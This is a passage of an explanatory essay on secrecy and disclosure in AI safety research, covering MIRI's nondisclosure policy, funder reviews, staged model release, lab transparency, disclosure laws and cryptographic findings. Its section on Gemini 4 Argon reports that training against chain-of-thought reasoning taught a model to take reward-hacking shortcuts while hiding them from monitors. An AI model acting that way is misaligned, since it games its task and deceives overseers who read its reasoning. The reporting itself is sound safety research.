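| Less scientific feedback | Unknown |
| Harder fundraising | MIRI raised about $6.4 million in 2020, compared with $5.1 million in 2018 |
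| Social and administrative costs | Unknown |

MIRI hired staff and raised money despite its secrecy, but the hiring began before it announced the secrecy policy, and nobody knows how many people would have joined a more open organisation. Open Philanthropy provided more than two-thirds of the money in 2020, and a large funder can ask questions in private that a small donor can't. The number of new donors fell by 27% in 2018, but the policy was public for only the last few weeks of that year, and a boom in cryptocurrency prices had increased donations the year before.

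The harm to the science is harder to estimate. Sabien rated the Agent Foundations work, much of it public, as a clear success because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought that a research push he dated to 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". This may be the project Soares had written about, although the dates don't quite match. The contrast is evidence for openness, but the two efforts differed in more than secrecy. The failed one was a large project built on a speculative idea, and might have failed even if it had been public. A secret programme also can't have the kind of success Sabien described, since other researchers can't adopt ideas they haven't seen.

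Publication might have shown why the project failed. Soares was left with three explanations, each with different implications for other teams. For example, if MIRI's programmers made mistakes, another team could try again, but if the theory was wrong, trying again would waste years. People outside MIRI also can't tell whether secrecy prevented harm, because they don't know whether the work contained an idea that would have helped careless developers.

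In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a forum user suggested, as a compromise, that for projects too dangerous to describe MIRI could publish the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still running. Sabien replied that MIRI didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because of danger. He said that donors who wanted a specific product should give less, and that MIRI's private estimates of whether projects would work seemed well calibrated. MIRI could have let others check that calibration, without revealing any research, by sealing its estimates at the start of each project and opening them at the end.

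MIRI could also still publish an account of the 2017 programme. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to the methods that companies now use and concluded that they hadn't found one, so the risk of speeding up those companies looks small. Only people who have seen the work can judge whether any of it remains dangerous. If some of it does, they could withhold that part, explain why, and release the rest.

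## How funders and outside reviewers judged the institute

Donors had to judge the institute's research without seeing much of it, and several explained publicly how they did so. They asked for papers, arguments, useful by-products or expert opinions, but none asked for an AGI design. When they had too little of this evidence, they relied on their trust in the staff.

### The 2011 conversation

On 10 May 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript and six weeks of follow-up emails.

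Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced specific papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew only a limited amount about its research. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He added that a Google AGI developer, Moshe Looks, had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn wanted the institute to work on tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly.

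Karnofsky then asked for something he could judge without understanding Friendliness. He argued that if the institute had unique insights into AGI, it should be able to produce commercial innovations in benign areas such as speech recognition and translation. These would bring in money and prestige, and would test the team. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use.

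Karnofsky's test made much more sense for a group that hoped to build the first AGI, and so would need that kind of engineering skill, than for a critic of other people's designs. Translation also turned out to be more closely tied to AGI than it looked in 2011. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on translation by Google researchers. A group that feared speeding up AGI had a reason to avoid building products such as translation tools.

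Karnofsky said he was struggling to find a way to evaluate the team and saw few technical credentials. Tallinn vouched for the staff, saying that as a lifelong programmer he had found them very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. But Luke Muehlhauser, who had started an internship at the institute a month earlier, later recalled that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting donations because he could see the organisation from the inside.

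They also disagreed about who had to prove what. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage, and concluded that the burden of proof fell on anyone who said the institute's work couldn't be useful. Amodei thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to what happened. A large danger is a good reason to fund work on it, but it doesn't show which organisation can do the work. A donor who declines to give is only expressing doubt and needs no counterargument, but Karnofsky did have to defend his prediction that new tools would almost certainly make the institute's work irrelevant before anyone built an AGI.

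### Was "tool AI" a rival design?

In the emails, Karnofsky proposed that an AGI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He sketched a program that would take a user's request, use a fixed set of data to predict the result of every possible action, score the results and report the best action without carrying it out.

Tallinn treated this as a design that Karnofsky had to defend. He asked what the program would do with an extremely hard mathematical question, and whether its owners would use it to improve its own code. He also pointed out that anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a short loop that acted on its recommendations. For the idea to count against the institute's work, he said, Karnofsky had to show that

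- the first AGI would almost certainly be of this kind;
- people were very unlikely to use it to create another kind;
- its predictions would have no side effects;
- none of the institute's significant work would apply to it.

Karnofsky replied that practically all software already worked this way, so other people should explain why AGI would be different. Since he was claiming that his kind of AGI was both likely and safer, he had to defend that claim, but he didn't have to provide a working design. His sketch fell well short of one. Nearly all the difficulty lay in the function that predicted outcomes, which Tallinn compared to a rug with every potential problem swept under it.

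By late June, Tallinn and Karnofsky had traced much of their disagreement to how likely each thought the whole scenario was. Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky gave it at least a 99% chance, and said his own figure was below 10%. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Neither had needed to see unpublished research to get that far.

Karnofsky returned to tool AI in his 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he complained that the institute had published practically nothing about it. This time the institute accepted the burden of answering him. Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, read a draft and commented that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put tool AI in the second group. Yudkowsky posted a reply about tool AI on 12 June, and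 Muehlhauser posted a broader one on 10 July.

Both men's predictions were partly right. AI companies first released chatbots that mainly answered questions, as Karnofsky might have expected. They then connected the same systems to other software and let them act, a step Tallinn had said would be easy and tempting.

### Karnofsky's complaint about disclosure

Tool AI was one of three main objections in Karnofsky's critique. The other two were that an AGI built to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous, and that the institute's picture of the future was too specific to be likely. Of these objections, he wrote that the institute "has not published anything that addresses them in a clear way". He also said its arguments were too vague for him to refute decisively. Goertzel had met the same problem two years earlier when he asked for a written argument.

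Karnofsky based the critique entirely on public information. He promised to read up to 50,000 words in reply, but only if the institute authorised them and cleared them for public release, so it couldn't use secret theory to persuade him. He was also open to being persuaded by impressive achievements or endorsements. People had told him that the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were supporters, but he had found no public statement from either endorsing the institute's specific views.

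More openness wouldn't have removed his first objection. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's argument that its AGI was Friendly, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. If he was right, having as many people as possible inspect a design, as Hibbard planned, would not make the design safe enough to run.

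In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute would have more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, and it had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain timeless decision theory for a leading journal. It had also published a list of the research problems it was working on, which took him 16 hours to write. He said that a lack of money hadn't held up many of these improvements. The danger of publishing hadn't held up the list either, since the institute released it as soon as somebody took the time to write it.

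### Results for everyone, or for one team

Karnofsky and Amodei met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in 2013, together with the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly plan to build its own Friendly AI or produce "public goods", results anyone could use.

Yudkowsky said that a Friendly AI didn't have to come from MIRI. But he thought builders couldn't leave safety for later, so he had never had much hope that giving a careless AGI project a set of results would make it safe. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later builders could add it. If Steinhardt was right, a published result might help even a team that had ignored safety until late in its work.

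### The 2016 review

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which, as InfluenceWatch notes, is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research before deciding how much to give. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The funder had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to help show what another hire might contribute. The funder also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who advised the funder.

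Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) read each of the first four papers. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who handled its AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI hadn't written up and wanted to keep confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who wrote reviews for the funder. This was close to using an inspector whom both sides trust, but Christiano wasn't a complete outsider. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser had said that Christiano was developing a theory of mathematical probability that came out of a MIRI workshop, and logical induction addresses the same subject.

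Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) lists the questions put to outside reviewers and advisers. The reviewers had to judge whether a paper was new, sound and significant, and how hard its results would be to match, such as whether a graduate student could make comparable progress in a month or it would take one of a few specialists six months. The advisers had to judge whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other approaches.

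The first paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its reviewers most. It showed how a logical system could reason about programs that check proofs about other programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried their method on a real self-updating program. Two advisers doubted that future AIs would reason mainly by proving theorems. One rated the paper's promise for safety as fairly typical, and the other rated it lower than usual.

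Another paper defined a standard, "inductive coherence", for a program that keeps improving its probabilities for mathematical statements. A reviewer calculated that the program's running time for its nth estimate grew double-exponentially with n. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the tenth estimate would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. An adviser found a problem more relevant to safety, which was that a program could meet the standard while being certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The standard would offer no protection if the program acted before correcting itself.

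These objections depend on details that a general description of the research would have left out.

Overall, reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the five items reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, although the five items were only a selection of its work. Open Philanthropy concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund.

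MIRI had told the funder in advance that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor ratings were weak evidence against the research, since reviewers would have given similar ratings to good work. But it would also be very hard for MIRI to show a funder that its work was good.

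Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its verdict, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. It also credited MIRI with drawing attention early to the problem of giving AI the right values, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) said the grant was the largest it had received.

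### Larger grants, shorter explanations

| Award | Amount | Term | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Doubt about its own negative verdict, and MIRI's past contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive outside review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with a committee setting the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | The same as in 2019 |

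The 2017 grant is the best evidence in this record that publishing helped MIRI. By then MIRI had released logical induction, and a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had reviewed the work very favourably. Open Philanthropy (2017) had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's research. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable, and it more than doubled its annual support. MIRI had presented the same result privately in 2016, and that had not been enough to bring such an increase. But the funder also said it had since made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

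MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in November 2018. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another grant three months later and increased it in November 2019. The explanation in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) is only a few sentences long and doesn't mention the policy. Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same explanation for a new grant in 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the previous one would cover about 60% of its budget for two years. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $4.25 million in general support before the policy and awarded about $10.4 million in the two years after it.

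Open Philanthropy had also become less open. In September 2016 it stopped writing in depth about most of its grants by default. A committee of staff and trusted outside advisers set the 2019 and 2020 amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from each organisation, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, and the funder averaged their votes. Averaging can hide a lot of disagreement, since five members who each vote for $3 million produce the same grant as four who vote for nothing and one who votes for $15 million.

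Open Philanthropy said that, through the committee, it was vetting these organisations less than it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them.

### Judging work that nobody could read

Two smaller grants came with more detailed explanations. One appears in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), where fund manager Oliver Habryka recommended $50,000 for MIRI. He cited logical induction as a sign of real progress, praised several hires, and argued that the core staff had shown integrity by working on AI risk when it brought neither money nor status. He therefore expected MIRI to be right often, even when he couldn't see why. He kept the grant small because MIRI already had enough money.

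A year later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Helen Toner recommended $100,000 for MIRI. She acknowledged that the institute was hard to evaluate, partly because it had decided to keep much of its research private. She relied on the team's track record, the quality of recent hires, and *The Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of one of MIRI's decision theory papers.

This evidence is more useful for judging the people than the secret research. A good paper shows that its authors can do good work of that kind. The papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed were on mathematical logic and probability theory, and Toner's example was philosophy, but much of the secret work was the search for an alternative to gradient descent. Someone can be excellent at decision theory and still choose an unworkable approach to machine learning. Hiring experienced programmers, as MIRI did, makes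 competent software more likely but doesn't improve the underlying idea.

Published papers can also be a misleading sample. They would make MIRI's research look worse than it was if MIRI held back its most powerful ideas because they were the most dangerous, and better if it held back projects that were going badly. A reviewer can't tell which is happening without some access to the private work. Donors who relied on the published explanations had no warning of the failure that Soares reported later in 2020. That failure doesn't prove that the grants were mistakes, since a funder that backs risky research should expect some projects to fail.

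Habryka also counted MIRI's other funders in its favour, including Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. That is reasonable if each of them investigated separately. If one funder's support doubles the odds that an organisation is doing good work, five independent funders would multiply the odds by 32. But if four of them are following the first, the odds only double. Open Philanthropy had also warned that its investigations were shallower than donors tended to think.

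## Publication rules at other AI safety organisations since 2019

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its results private by default, so donors who couldn't read its research had to trust the researchers. In February 2019, OpenAI tried a compromise. It began releasing a language model in stages, watching how people used each version before releasing the next.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

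In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four stages. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also withheld the training data.

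OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" before it released the largest version of GPT-2. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need one. OpenAI couldn't tell which without a comparable model released all at once. Researchers argued about the decision to delay, though *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some still recommend releasing models in stages.

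People outside OpenAI could also build and release their own versions of its models. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own version of the largest model and would release it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. Two recent graduates of Brown University released theirs in August, while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Leaks can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI initially offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, but somebody leaked the model's weights 12 days later.

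During a staged release, the developer usually chooses who gets early access, so outside auditors may worry about losing that access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access instead.

### Conjecture's three labels

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, which wrote its rules in 2022. The company expected its safety research to find ways of making AI more capable, and it wanted to stop those from bringing AGI closer. Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, staff label every project secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. They may share public projects with anyone, but should use discretion.

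Project leaders and a coordinator make most of the decisions under Conjecture's policy. Staff have clear instructions for handling a dangerous idea but little guidance on recognising one, apart from a list of five kinds of information to presume hazardous. Two careful project leaders could therefore label the same result differently. While drafting the policy, Conjecture planned to ask alignment researchers elsewhere whether it should publish each piece of work. That would have given it a check on its own judgement, but would also have meant telling more people about the work.

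Unlike MIRI's rule, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* requires someone to choose a label for each project. It also asks staff for "meta-honesty". They shouldn't volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks directly, they should admit that they are following a policy that hides things and explain why. An outsider who asks can learn that a secrecy policy is in force, but not whether the hidden work is any good.

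### What the laboratories say about their models

The largest AI laboratories have commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold research. In 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, architecture and training data out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic said the same year that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. When a company gives commercial and safety reasons together, outsiders can't tell whether either reason alone would have led it to withhold the work.

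Companies publish safety documents about their models, known as model cards or system cards, but not always on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", and a week later Fortune (2025) reported that it still hadn't appeared. When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that Google either hadn't finished its safety testing or had a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to every user. Google was calling the model a "preview" at the time, although people could already use it.

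Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how much developers had published by July 2025. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages, including eight on the most serious risks and half a page on external testing. Another developer's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations. Google has since disclosed more. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has more than 90 pages, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists documents for even its minor audio and image models. However, page counts measure effort better than usefulness, since a long report can still omit the result a critic needs.

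Safety teams inside the companies also publish some research on commercial models. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a Google team took versions of two Gemini models that had completed only the first, general stage of training and trained them on example answers. These models scored much like the finished products on safety tests, so the later stages of training had apparently changed little. This surprised the researchers, which they gave as a reason for telling other safety researchers.

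Independent groups can publish their own ideas freely but often need a company's permission to publish what they learn from its models. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent they involved outside evaluators.

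Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles Conjecture's meta-honesty, but is backed by a legal penalty. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

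The European Union relies more on disclosure to regulators. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that regulators can demand. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Those who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice send the regulator a detailed safety report on each model, but the public may see only a summary.

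Neither law makes a developer publish an AI's design. Nor does either ask its critics for one.

### How the companies score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the latest edition of a survey that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its model, the model itself and what happens after release. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports about themselves, and the researchers prepared reports on six others. They then sent each company its initial scores and heard its objections before settling the final scores.

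The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the other 12 averaged about 36. The average in the 2024 edition was 58, but the researchers redesigned the indicators in early 2025 and assessed a different group of companies, so the fall doesn't measure how much any one company changed.

Each indicator counts equally. Google earned a point for naming the program that collects its web data and explaining how website owners can opt out, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. That helps the owners, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether Gemini is safe. A company could improve its score considerably without publishing any evidence for its safety plan. It could also lose points for withholding information that Bostrom would have advised it to withhold.

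### Google's results on hidden cheating

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon discloses how one kind of training can teach a model to hide its cheating. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating, such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. If developers punish a model for mentioning shortcuts, it may learn to take them without mentioning them.

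Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from an existing small training run that acted directly on the written reasoning and was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

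If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the model would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and about 46 at the end, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed roughly four times as many. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less, although two runs are a small sample.

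Google published these figures voluntarily. SB 53 defines critical incidents by harm or serious danger, so a result from a small experiment would be unlikely to qualify. Outsiders couldn't check the figures directly. The report covers independent testing of the model's potential for misuse, but people who test a finished model can't examine a training run that never became part of it. Outsiders could compare the result with *CoT Monitoring*, in which OpenAI researchers reported the same effect in March 2025. Punishing suspicious reasoning improved the model's behaviour at first, but with enough training the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Other laboratories could test for this effect themselves, and Google's figures give little help to anyone trying to build a more powerful model.

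The published response was mild. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quoted the passage on LessWrong and raised a related worry that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any current model, and nobody had known because the test for this didn't exist when Google released the model. Rauno Arike replied that the model seemed unusual in several ways. Cheng's example shows a limit of any disclosure rule, since a company can't publish results from a test that doesn't exist yet.

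Anthropic had a worse reception for accidentally exposing the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* calls this at least the second independent incident of its kind, and warns that the same failure with a more powerful system could be disastrous. The criticism is fair, because repeated accidents are evidence about how carefully a company works. But only Anthropic could measure the 8%. As Hibbard found when Yudkowsky chose his journal article as an example, people criticise the mistakes they can read about. A company that never looked for the error, or found it and kept quiet, would have seemed more careful than Anthropic. Critics can correct for this by asking every laboratory whether it has checked for the same error.

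### Two kinds of cryptographic discovery

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide when to reveal new cryptographic attacks, a question cryptographers have debated for decades. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two attacks found with one of the company's models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a deliberately shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), Anthropic said it had asked outside academics to validate the results, sent advance copies to government and industry, and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's developers.

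Anthropic followed a similar procedure in November, when a model found a quantum attack on lattice cryptography. This type of cryptography relies on certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions being hard to solve, and the United States uses it in two of its new encryption and signature standards. On 16 November Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the panel released its own assessment the same day.

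The attack concerns how quickly the systems become harder to break as they grow. If n is the size of each component, the number of steps for a fixed number of components grows roughly as

n^(log n)

times a constant in the exponent. Ignoring that constant and using logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If the cost grew as 2ⁿ, the same change would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². These figures illustrate only the rate of growth. As CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the improvement doesn't apply to them in a simple way.

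Anthropic posted the mathematics with proofs that a computer can verify, so outsiders could check the theorems without trusting the company or its model. The panel addressed how many resources the attack would need in practice, which the proofs couldn't settle. Within a day, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits that the results didn't break lattice cryptography. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

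The two weeks of confidentiality did some harm. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* recounts how vague posts by employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings alarmed cryptographers. Such hints combine the drawbacks of secrecy and disclosure, because they show rivals and attackers where to look but give everyone else nothing to check.

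CIRG welcomed the research but asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. If a laboratory spends a month attacking a system and fails, that is some evidence that the system is secure, but others can use it only if the laboratory reports the failure. The same request would be appropriate for safety research.

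Other discoveries stayed secret. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

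The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's lattice work. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of it through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those were questions "for NSA".

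There is good reason to treat the two cases differently. Nobody can carry out the lattice attack, so publishing it gives defenders years to improve their systems. An attack on cryptography in use could help criminals at once, and replacing the affected software everywhere takes a long time. But the public doesn't know who decided to withhold the second discovery or when it will be released. Outsiders have to rely on officials who have seen the evidence but also have their own interests, since intelligence agencies exploit weaknesses in encryption as well as repair them. A promised publication date, or a named panel like CIRG with access to the findings, would make the secrecy easier to trust without revealing the attack.

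### Do critics still have to offer a plan?

Nobody expected Anthropic to design a replacement for HAWK or the lattice standards before it announced its attacks. CIRG wanted more alternatives, but it asked the standards bodies to provide them. Cryptographers still accept an attack on its own merits, as they did with MD5.

Criticism of a laboratory's safety work can be just as self-contained. Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's public safety roadmap had no alignment goal, which anyone could confirm by reading it. Redwood Research didn't need to train a frontier model to argue that a company shouldn't repeat a mistake.

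People who reject the laboratories' whole plan are still asked for an alternative, though now it is a policy instead of a design. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, debated him the following month and proposed rules modelled on the regulation of medicines, under which a company would have to show that its system met safety standards before releasing it.

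The signatories had recommended a law as well as saying that the companies' plans were unsafe, so Ball was entitled to ask how the law would work. They didn't owe him a safe design for superintelligence, and he didn't ask for one. Under Tegmark's proposal, the company would have to produce the evidence of safety, and a critic would only have to find flaws in it.
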